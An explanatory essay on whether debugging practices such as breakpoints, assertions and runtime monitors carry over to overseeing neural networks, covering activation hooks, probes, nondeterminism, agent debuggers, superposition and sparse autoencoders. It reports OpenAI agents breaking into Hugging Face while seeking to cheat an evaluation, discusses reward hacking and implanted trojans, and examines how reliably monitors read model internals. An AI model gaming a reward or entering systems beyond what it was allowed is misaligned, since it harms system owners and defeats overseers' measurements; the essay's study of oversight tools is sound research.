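# Can Software Debugging Practices Transfer to the Oversight of Neural Networks?

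## What debugging tools assume and what a neural network offers

Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a fault in a computer program. The standard tools let an engineer pause a running program, inspect its data, check that the data obey a rule, or end the program when it breaks one. Researchers now build similar tools for trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. An automatic process, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that make up such a network. The tools are meant for oversight, which here means detecting, explaining and stopping unwanted behaviour.

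Some debugging of neural networks concerns the training code, the program that adjusts those numbers. A badly set learning rate or wrongly scaled data will spoil training. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a software-engineering laboratory's account of its own work, describes tools for finding such problems. DeepLocalize (2021) records the values that pass between layers during training and reports which layer or setting caused the problem. DeepDiagnosis (2022) checks for eight kinds of error condition and suggests a repair.

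Training code can run exactly as its programmers intended and still produce a model that behaves badly. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, opens *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) with an example. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire classes this as reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score by some route other than the intended task. The faults discussed here are of this kind, in what a model has learned.

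### A faulty program and four tools

Andreas Zeller, a computer scientist who works on automated debugging, begins the textbook chapter *Introduction to Debugging* with a short function in the language Python. It should take a line of a web page and return the text without the markup, the tags in angle brackets that tell a browser how to display it. Here is a faulty version, with the variables renamed:

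```
 1  def strip_markup(text):
 2      in_tag = False
 3      in_quote = False
 4      result = ""
 5      for ch in text:
 6          if ch == '<' and not in_quote:
 7              in_tag = True
 8          elif ch == '>' and not in_quote:
 9              in_tag = False
10          elif ch == '"' or ch == "'" and in_tag:
11              in_quote = not in_quote
12          elif not in_tag:
13              result = result + ch
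14      return result
```

The function reads the text one character at a time. Between a `<` and the matching `>`, `in_tag` is true and the function discards what it reads. The variable `in_quote` is needed because a quotation inside a tag may contain a `>` that does not close the tag. Line 10 should therefore switch `in_quote` only inside a tag, but Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition holds for every double quotation mark, even outside a tag. Given `"foo"`, the function returns `foo`, without the quotation marks. Given `"<b>foo</b>"`, it returns `<b>foo</b>`, with the tags still there. Putting brackets around the two comparisons, `(ch == '"' or ch == "'") and in_tag`, fixes both errors.

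A breakpoint stops a program whenever it reaches a chosen place. In GDB, the GNU project's debugger, an engineer specifies the place by line number, function or memory address, and can attach a condition. GDB serves languages such as C, and Python has a debugger that works in much the same way. With a breakpoint on line 11, the program stops at the first character of `"foo"`, and the engineer sees that `in_tag` is false, so a line meant to run inside tags has run outside one. The engineer can also change variables during the stop and then let the program continue, as GDB's *Stopping and Continuing* explains. If the engineer resets `in_quote` to false just after line 11 has run on the opening mark of `"<b>foo</b>"`, the tags disappear from the output, which shows that the wrong value of `in_quote` kept them there.

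A watchpoint stops the program when a named piece of data changes, so the engineer need not guess where that will happen. A watchpoint on `in_quote` would stop the loop at both quotation marks in `"foo"`. Without hardware support, GDB steps through the program and tests the value at each step, which is hundreds of times slower than a normal run, according to GNU's *Setting watchpoints*.

An assertion is a condition that must hold at a given point in the run; if it fails, the program raises an error. With the variables renamed, Zeller's assertion for this function is `assert in_tag or not in_quote`, placed at the top of the loop. It rules out being inside a tag's quotation while outside any tag. With the faulty line 10 in place, the assertion fails on the second character of `"foo"`, one character after the program's state becomes wrong and before any output appears. The rule is deliberately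 modest because, as Zeller points out, a full check of the function's result would be as complex to write as the function.

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that observes a running system and reacts when the system violates a stated property. The engineer writes the property, has the program send the monitor a record of events, and decides what should happen when the property is violated. For this function, one usable property is that the output never contains `<`, since a correct version always discards that character. A monitor that withheld any output containing `<` would catch `<b>foo</b>`. It would still let through `foo` with its quotation marks missing, because the property doesn't cover quotation marks.

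### What the tools take for granted

This program's state is divided into named variables with fixed meanings. For example, `in_quote` records only whether the current character is inside a quotation. The run is also divided into discrete steps, so an engineer can search for the first step at which the state goes wrong. The search is harder in a large program, but it still has a definite target. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) shows a single state of the GNU C compiler with 42,991 variables, and a run consists of millions to billions of such states.

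Debugging tools also assume that runs can be repeated. Reading a variable only shows what happened in one run. To show that a wrong value caused a failure, the engineer has to rerun the program with only that value changed and see the failure disappear. Zeller concludes that nobody can prove causality in a program without determinism, meaning that the same input and starting state always give the same run.

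Debugging tools also assume a specification, an exact statement of what the program may and may not do. Automated experiments can find the cause of an output, but whether that cause is an error depends on what the program was meant to do. Without a formal specification, in Zeller's phrase, "there are no errors, only surprises", and the programmer has to decide which surprises are unwelcome.

Last, debugging tools assume that a defect sits at some place in the code and that an edit there removes it. *Introduction to Debugging* says that before anyone edits the code, a diagnosis should explain both how the failure came about and why the code is incorrect. A programmer who skips the second explanation can add a special case for the one input that failed, which makes the test pass but leaves the defect in place for every other input.

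### The forward pass of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, networks that take in text and return a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text such as common words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token in the input. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

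A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and it is the only part of the network that moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and multiplies by another table to return to the original length. The intermediate values are the outputs of the block's neurons. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at token i when it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, the layer computes

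yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

and xᵢ′ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final table turns the vector at the last token into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. That completes one forward pass. The software around the network then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or, at the setting called temperature 0, always the likeliest one. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 words takes several hundred forward passes.

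The entries of the tables are the weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, including the residual stream and the neurons' outputs. In a model with 80 layers and a stream 8,192 numbers wide, the stream alone accounts for about 655,000 activations per token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all the activations exactly.

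In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares these parts to those of a program. In his comparison, the weights correspond to a compiled program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to memory. A variable corresponds to a neuron or to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Olah is comparing the weights to code that a programmer has to reverse-engineer, rather than to source code written to be read.

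### Which assumptions are in doubt

Debugging tools assume that a program has discrete steps and repeatable runs, and a transformer has both, with some qualifications. It is doubtful whether a transformer has the other things these tools assume, which are named variables, a specification, and defects that can each be traced to one editable place.

A language model computes layer by layer and generates its answer token by token, so an engineer can pause it at well-defined points. But reaching one of these points is less informative than reaching a line of code. Line 11 of the faulty function runs only when the condition on line 10 holds, so an engineer who sees the program reach line 11 knows that the condition held. A standard transformer performs the same operations in the same order on every input, so an engineer who pauses it at layer 20 learns nothing until somebody has interpreted the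 numbers there. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they send each token through only some of their blocks.

Repeatability is mostly a matter of resources. Temperature 0 removes the random choice of tokens, yet commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the answers differ from then on. The lab's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different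 answers, identical for the first 102 tokens, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), found that the number and version of the chips can also change answers.

With the same batch, though, the forward pass repeats exactly, and engineers can write the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown from doing this at about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. That slowdown is tolerable for a researcher who wants to rerun a failure, though perhaps not for a company serving millions of users. An agent that searches the live web is harder to rerun because the web may have changed since the first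 run.

The lack of named variables is a deeper problem. Someone who reverse-engineers a compiled program has no names either, but most bytes of the program's memory stand for a single thing. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Olah regards splitting the activations into separately understandable parts as essential to the whole enterprise. The hypothesis is now in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more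 than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers have to work out the names by studying the finished network, because nobody assigned them beforehand.

Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts how ordinary software and neural networks are made. Ordinary software goes from design documents to source code to a compiled program, while a network goes straight from a training objective to trained weights, with no document specifying what each part should do. The objective is a poor substitute for a specification because a model that cheats its way to a high score, known as reward hacking, has still met the objective as measured. Engineers can specify narrow properties exactly, such as that a model never prints a certain password, but nobody has an equally exact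 definition of deceiving a user.

The remaining difficulty is locating the defect. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* argues that a network's misbehaviour can't be traced to a single line, as a conventional program's can, because its cause is spread across the weights. Yet IRepair, a 2025 method from the same laboratory, looks for the small part of a language model most responsible for an error and concentrates the repair there. When used to reduce toxic output, it corrected more errors than the standard approach and disturbed the rest of the model far less. The strict assumption of one faulty line therefore fails, but there is at least some support for the looser assumption that some parts of a network are much more responsible for an error than others.

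### Two views of the analogy

Goodfire has built a business on the comparison between models and software. In April 2026 it released Silico, a platform for inspecting and altering models, which it advertises with the line "Build AI models the way you write software". Goodfire says Silico decomposes a model into interpretable features, checks its internal state for problems such as undertraining, and diagnoses failures before the model goes into use. Goodfire's earlier *on optimism for interpretability* starts from the point that anyone who builds an application must be able to understand, edit and debug it, and argues that the same should be possible with models. There is demand for such tools. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026 while OpenAI staff were trying to work out why the company's AI had caused security breaches, according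 to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026).

Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, was less enthusiastic in MIT Technology Review's article on the release. Bereska said that Silico adds "precision to the alchemy", but that calling the work engineering makes it sound more principled than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review Bereska co-wrote, describes the aim of such research as a complete account of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (a program in outline). A tool that finds some features and adjusts some behaviours may be useful, but it falls far short of that aim.

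The two sides are partly talking about different things. Goodfire's claim is about what a developer can do with a model, while Bereska's is about how well anyone understands why it works. Programmers fixed many bugs with print statements and guesswork, so a tool can be useful with little principle behind it, but its usefulness then has to be shown case by case.

Casper, in *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proposed testing a tool by implanting a bug, known as a trojan, that makes a network misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the input, and then checking whether people can identify the trojan with the tool's help. This gets around the missing specification, because the experimenter knows what is wrong. Casper first tried 16 feature-attribution tools, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. Even on examples that contained the trigger,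 most did no better than an edge detector, a simple image filter that ignores the network. Tools that generate new inputs from the network were more useful when no triggering examples were available, but none let people pick the right trojan out of eight options more than half the time.

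## Breakpoints: pausing a model and reading its internal state

Researchers inspect a running network by attaching a hook, a function that executes whenever the computation reaches a chosen part of the network. The hook serves as a breakpoint. It can copy or change the activations at that point before the forward pass continues.

### How a hook works

Most language models run on PyTorch, a software library that represents a network as nested modules: the whole model, its layers, their attention and MLP blocks, and the tables of weights inside the blocks. A researcher can attach a hook to any of these modules. The hook runs either just before the module, with access to its input, or just after it, with access to both its input and its output.

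Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Here it is with some variables renamed and an extra line, line 5, that saves a copy of the activations:

```
1  table = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
2  neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
3  saved = []
4  def on_reach(module, inputs):
5      saved.append(inputs[0][:, -1].clone())
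6      inputs[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10
7  hook = table.register_forward_pre_hook(on_reach)
8  output = model(**prompt)
9  hook.remove()
```

Line 1 selects the last table of the MLP block in layer 16, counting from 0. This table takes the outputs of the block's neurons as input. Line 7 attaches the function `on_reach` to the table, and line 8 starts a forward pass on the prompt "The truth is the". The model computes layers 0 to 15, then layer 16's attention block and the outputs of its neurons, and then PyTorch calls `on_reach`. Line 5 copies the neurons' outputs at the last token (position −1), and line 6 sets three of those outputs to 10. When the function returns, the model multiplies the altered values by the table and runs the remaining 15 layers. With this edit, it continues the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers call this kind of edit steering.

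Because `on_reach` is ordinary Python, a researcher could put a debugger's breakpoint inside it and pause the run there for as long as they liked. Most researchers instead write their reads and edits in advance and let the model run without pausing. The library nnsight is designed for this approach. Users write the same edit as one line inside a marked block of code, and nnsight merges it with the model's own operations before the run starts. It can also send the experiment to a shared server that hosts models too large for the researcher's own machine. However, users can see values only after the run ends, and only those they asked to save. Outsiders cannot set hooks in closed commercial models because the companies do not release the weights.

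Hooks also have limits. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that PyTorch's hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, not the values computed midway through them. Attention scores, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, often never reach the chip's main memory, because fast attention software computes them in small pieces and discards them. Reading a value can even change the result, causing a small heisenbug, the programmers' term for a fault that changes when someone observes it. This can happen because compilers merge neighbouring operations, and a reading point between two of them forces the chip to write out, and round, a number it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. In a small Qwen model, most reading points left the output identical to the last bit, but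 reading two of the attention block's internal vectors (queries and keys) in a 16-bit format changed it.

Speed is a bigger practical obstacle. Serving software, which runs models for many users at once, records the chip's operations for a forward pass and then replays the recording without involving the main processor. A Python hook runs on the main processor, so it breaks the recording. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which saves one layer's activations in the serving program vLLM, has to turn recording off for its hook to run. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured how much editing a single layer slows a model. The time between tokens rose by 154% with nnsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. Their own system, OrigaMI, builds the reads and edits into the recording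 and added only 1.2%. The slowdown therefore comes mostly from how the research tools run, and a company could read activations in daily use while avoiding nearly all of it.

### Stepping, conditions and saved state

A researcher can step through a model token by token, or layer by layer using a hook on each layer. The natural place for a real pause is between tokens, when the forward pass is complete and the surrounding software has control. The software has not yet picked the next token, so the user has not seen it.

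A conditional breakpoint fits into the same gap. Suppose someone has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and gives a score for some concept. In its simplest form the probe is a list of weights `w`, one for each number in the residual stream, and the loop that generates text becomes:

```
while not finished:
    scores, h = forward_pass(text, cache)
    if dot(w, h) > threshold:
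        pause()
    text = text + pick(scores)
```

Here `h` is the residual stream at the newest token after a chosen layer, and `dot` multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

The condition can also act within a single pass. In an example from Blum and colleagues, OrigaMI compares the activations h at layer 12 with a stored vector c that represents some kind of request:

h · c / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) > θ

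The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If it exceeds the threshold θ, OrigaMI adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 to promote refusal. The condition must come from an earlier layer than the edit, and OrigaMI's compiler rejects programs that break this rule. This version doesn't pause the model, because stopping the forward pass for one request would delay the others in its batch. Instead, the chip tests the condition and applies the edit for each request separately.

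Debuggers can also save a program's state and return to it. For a language model, most of that state is the attention cache, which stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in every layer so that the software doesn't have to recompute them at each pass. The next pass needs only this cache and the text so far. A researcher can copy both, let the model continue, then return to the same point and try another token or another edit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes in a 16-bit format, so keeping several copies is practical.

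The cache affects what hooks receive and how long edits last. On the first pass, a hook receives the activations for the whole prompt, and on each later pass it receives only those for the newest token. To record a whole answer, a tool has to collect activations from each pass, as *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes for models split across several chips. An edit at token 50 continues to affect later passes because the layers above use the edited activations to compute keys and values, which the software caches. To undo the edit, a researcher has to discard the cache from token 50 onward and recompute it.

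### 131 million numbers without labels

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Pausing it after 1,000 tokens therefore exposes 32 × 4,096 × 1,000 = 131,072,000 numbers, even if we count only one vector per layer and token. That is about 3,000 times the number of variables in Zeller's snapshot of the GNU C compiler. The neurons' outputs add another 459 million. The compiler's variables also had names, whereas an activation has only an address, such as layer 16, token 1,000, entry 394, and working out what it means is a separate research problem.

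Some faults can be found without any labels. *Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a library of the same name that records chosen activations, mostly during training, and displays them in a browser next to a diagram of how they depend on one another. When a value is abnormally large, the user can trace it back through the diagram, comparing each step with the average over other inputs, to find the earliest step that looks unusual. This is very close to ordinary debugging, and it works because the user can see that a value is far from the average without knowing what it represents. But a model that deceives a user may have no activation that stands out in this way. Comgra's users must also choose beforehand what to record, since recording everything is impractical, and they have to repeat the run if they leave out a value they need.

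The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is a simple first way to get words out of the numbers. It takes the model's last step, in which a final table U turns the rescaled residual stream into token scores, or logits, and applies that step early, to the stream h after some middle layer:

early scores = U · rescale(h)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals h plus what the later layers add. The early scores are therefore the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. For example, when GPT-2 is given text that breaks off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the scores at a middle layer favour "oreceptor", and those at later layers favour the correct "oregressive".

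The logit lens works only if a model's middle layers represent information in roughly the same way as its last layer, which is not true of every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it appears to work, its output can be hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper's tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer before converting its activations into predictions. Both lenses produce a list of candidate next tokens. If a model's activations contain a sign that it is being tested, for example, either lens will reveal this only if it affects the next token.

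### Replaying a run

An engineer whose program has failed will usually run it again and pause it before the failure to inspect its state. With a language model on a busy server, the second run may differ from the first even if nobody has changed anything, because the number of other requests affects the batch size, which affects the rounding. Low-precision formats make this worse. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps so few digits that between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. LMSYS ran a prompt taken from the first 2,048 tokens of a long text through its serving software 50 times, in batches of varying composition. It got between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention software, and only one after it turned on deterministic mode.

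In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how far this disturbs activations and the probes that read them. Khatri trained 864 probes on runs with a batch size of 4, one for each combination of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B), two tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting spam text messages), three number formats, four layers, four token positions and three kinds of probe. Gemma's activations overflowed one of the 16-bit formats, fp16, and excluding those runs left 768 probes. Khatri then tested each remaining probe at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in every format that worked.

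In bf16, a change of batch size alone moved the activations of the two larger models at the end of the prompt by about 1% of their length. In fp16, which keeps three more binary digits, they moved about an eighth as much. In the 32-bit format fp32 they were almost always identical. To see what this did to the probes, Khatri compared the same probe's verdicts on the same examples in pairs of runs:

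| Token the probe reads | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that changed | Where both runs had the same tokens | Where the tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

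At the 20th token, nine times as many verdicts changed as the accuracy figure suggests. Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Here, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other.

Khatri still calls the probes stable, because nearly all the changes in their output came from changes in the generated text. In bf16, a new batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs had diverged, so the probe received different input from then on. Where the tokens matched, its classification changed in at most about one in 700 cases. The model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top candidates are often so close that a small numerical error can change which one it picks. A probe chooses between only two classes, and most examples lie well away from its boundary.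 These errors also left the ranking of examples by score almost unchanged.

This is good evidence that rounding does not make a probe unreliable, at least on easy tasks. It is less reassuring for anyone who acts on single alarms raised partway through an answer. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because they work on harder cases, their thresholds are set to give few false alarms, and production servers use batches much larger than 16.

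The study also matters for investigating an alarm afterwards. An engineer who resubmits the prompt may get a different answer and therefore different activations. If the server saved the tokens the model produced, the engineer can feed the prompt and answer back in as fixed text, and the two runs will differ only by rounding. Experiments that edit an activation and then let the model continue generating are harder to repeat. Unless the edited and unedited runs perform the arithmetic in the same way, a different answer could come from either the edit or a difference in batching.

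### Pausing an agent between actions

Breakpoints work almost the same way in agents as in ordinary software. An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that sends the model prompts, runs the tool calls it outputs and returns the results. The program can pause between any two of these steps, and a developer can then read data such as a message and its sender, or a tool's name and arguments. The developer also learns something from whether the agent reaches a given step, because its steps vary from run to run.

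*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for debugging teams of agents that exchange messages. It saves every agent's state before each message. The user can step through the messages, go back to an earlier one, rewrite it and let the team continue from there. In the first part of the user study, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs. They described the errors equally well with the full tool and with a version that could not rewind. In the second part, eight other people had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. Two succeeded, both by editing early messages. Participants rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5, but they often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the model's replies vary even without an edit.

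A later study, *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), found a larger benefit from a debugger with breakpoints before and after every model query and tool call. Adding the debugger to each of three existing agents took about 40 changed lines of code. Among twelve participants, those using AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those using ordinary logs, but the two groups understood an agent's behaviour about equally well (67% against 64%). Hutter and Pradel report the difference in bug-finding as statistically significant. For each of the two bugs, though, the count was three out of five against one out of six, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The bugs were also in the agents' ordinary code, not in what the model had learned, and participants studied recorded runs. The result therefore supports AgentStepper's display,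 which summarises each step and shows every change to the files, more than it supports pausing. Participants in the *DiLLS* (2026) study likewise only diagnosed problems, without modifying an agent and running it again. The evidence for live pausing and editing still comes largely from AGDebugger's eight users.

Recording makes agents easier to rerun. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) saves every tool response, alters one to simulate a fault, and replays the others until the agent does something new. From then on, the agent's tool calls go to the real tools. For the weakest of the five agents tested, adding automatic retries raised the success rate after a timeout from as little as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date data, none of the remedies tested raised that agent's success rate much above 40%. *Chronicle* (2026) also records the model's replies, so a full replay needs no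 model, and it reproduced six recorded failures identically 20 times over. But once a developer changes something the model has to respond to, there is no recorded reply to use, and only repeated runs will show whether the change helped.

Rewinding also cannot undo changes an agent has made outside the system. AGDebugger can return a browsing agent to an earlier web page, but it cannot restore the website's earlier state, and as Epperson and colleagues note, nobody can unsend an email. For actions that rewinding cannot undo, the breakpoint has to come before the tool call.

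## Variables: where concepts are stored in a network

Compilers for languages such as C can write a symbol table alongside the program. The table gives each variable's name, its location in memory, and its type, which determines how to interpret the bytes there. In a C version of `strip_markup`, an engineer who asks for `in_quote` gets the value stored at that variable's location. The value is exact, and overwriting it leaves `in_tag` unchanged.

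Training produces no such table, so researchers have to build one from the trained network. They have tried three kinds of address for a concept: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features that people can interpret.

### Neurons and directions

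A neuron is a convenient address because it has a fixed place in the network and its value is one number. But many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Neuron 1506 responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

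A direction is a more general kind of address. It is a list of weights d, one for each activation in the layer, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The reading for the concept is the dot product h · d, where h is the vector of activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many neurons, so a suitable direction can give a reliable reading even though no single neuron does.

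Single entries in the residual stream have no special status. If someone rotated the stream, so that every entry became a mixture of all the old ones, and then adjusted each table that reads from the stream or writes to it, the model would give the same outputs, but entry 394 would mean something else. This doesn't work inside an MLP block, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron's value separately. Concepts therefore tend somewhat to line up with neurons there, although some neurons are still polysemantic, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*.

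### What happens when directions overlap

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks get round this limit by using directions that overlap. The smallest example puts three concepts, A, B and C, into two numbers by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.866)

c = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. When one concept is present at strength 1, the readings for the other two are therefore −0.5 instead of 0. A network can clean this up with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

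| Concepts present | Activations | Readings of A, B, C | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept can be read exactly when it is present alone. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel, which looks the same as none being present. How much this matters depends on how often the concepts coincide. If they occur independently, two or more coincide in only 0.03% of inputs when each is present in 1% of inputs, but in half of inputs when each is present in half. The code is therefore usable only when concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

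Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This could explain polysemantic neurons. In the three-concept example, the first number changes with all three concepts and the second with both B and C, so someone who studied the numbers one at a time would call both polysemantic.

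Real models have far more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, typically overlap by about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Even among 100,000 random directions, the closest pair overlaps by only about 0.1. If sᵢ is the strength of concept i and dᵢ its direction, the reading for that concept is

h · dᵢ = sᵢ + Σ sⱼ (dⱼ · dᵢ)

where the sum runs over every other concept j. The sum is interference. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so k other concepts at strength 1 add noise of about √k/64. For 100 concepts the noise is 0.16. For 4,096 it is 1, as large as the signal.

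Suppose a monitor counts a concept as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 100 other concepts active, the monitor wrongly reports an absent concept about once in 1,500 readings. That error rate may be acceptable for tracking one concept, but it is a bigger problem for listing every concept in the model's state. If the model stores 100,000 concepts, the list would include about 70 absent concepts along with the 100 present ones. These figures assume that concepts point in random directions. A trained network could have less interference if concepts that often occur together point in well-separated directions, or more if related concepts point in similar ones.

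Overlap also prevents the exact reads that debuggers rely on. If there were at most 4,096 concepts and none of their directions was a combination of the others, someone who knew all the directions could solve for every strength exactly. With 100,000 concepts, there are more unknowns than equations, so recovering the strengths means searching for a small set of concepts that accounts for the activations. This can work only if few concepts are active.

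### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a trained shortcut for that search. In its basic form it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h − tᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line computes the strength of feature i from a reading direction eᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, which cuts off the small readings that interference produces. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features and a constant c. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises active features, so that only a few are active on each token. The number of features, m, is usually many times the width of the stream. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a closely related kind of network has 49,152 features for each layer of GPT-2 Small, whose stream is 768 numbers wide.

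The features come without names, so a language model usually writes a label for each one after reading text that activates it, which produces a kind of symbol table. On Neuronpedia, a public site that displays such features, the label for feature 52000 at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B is "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". One bad label is little evidence about the rest, and the labelling model may be at fault. But an engineer who searched the labels for a concept could easily miss a feature described like this.

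The table is also incomplete, because ĥ never matches h exactly. Researchers can measure how much this matters by replacing h with ĥ and letting the model continue. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, a single replacement usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but what they leave out could still include the part of the state that an investigator needs.

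Experiments in 2025 showed that this matters for detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with classifiers built on raw activations, using 113 datasets. They included conditions such as scarce examples, wrong labels and distribution shift, where clean features should have helped most. The features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature did clearly worse, and one using about twenty did well on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the probe.

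An autoencoder's advantage is that nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. That makes it a candidate for exploring an unfamiliar state, whereas a probe requires someone to collect examples of the concept first. However, the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had only about 30% of their features in common.

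### Cammarata's case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped build the case for superposition, but he rejects that case in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks a network's own neurons are the right units to study.

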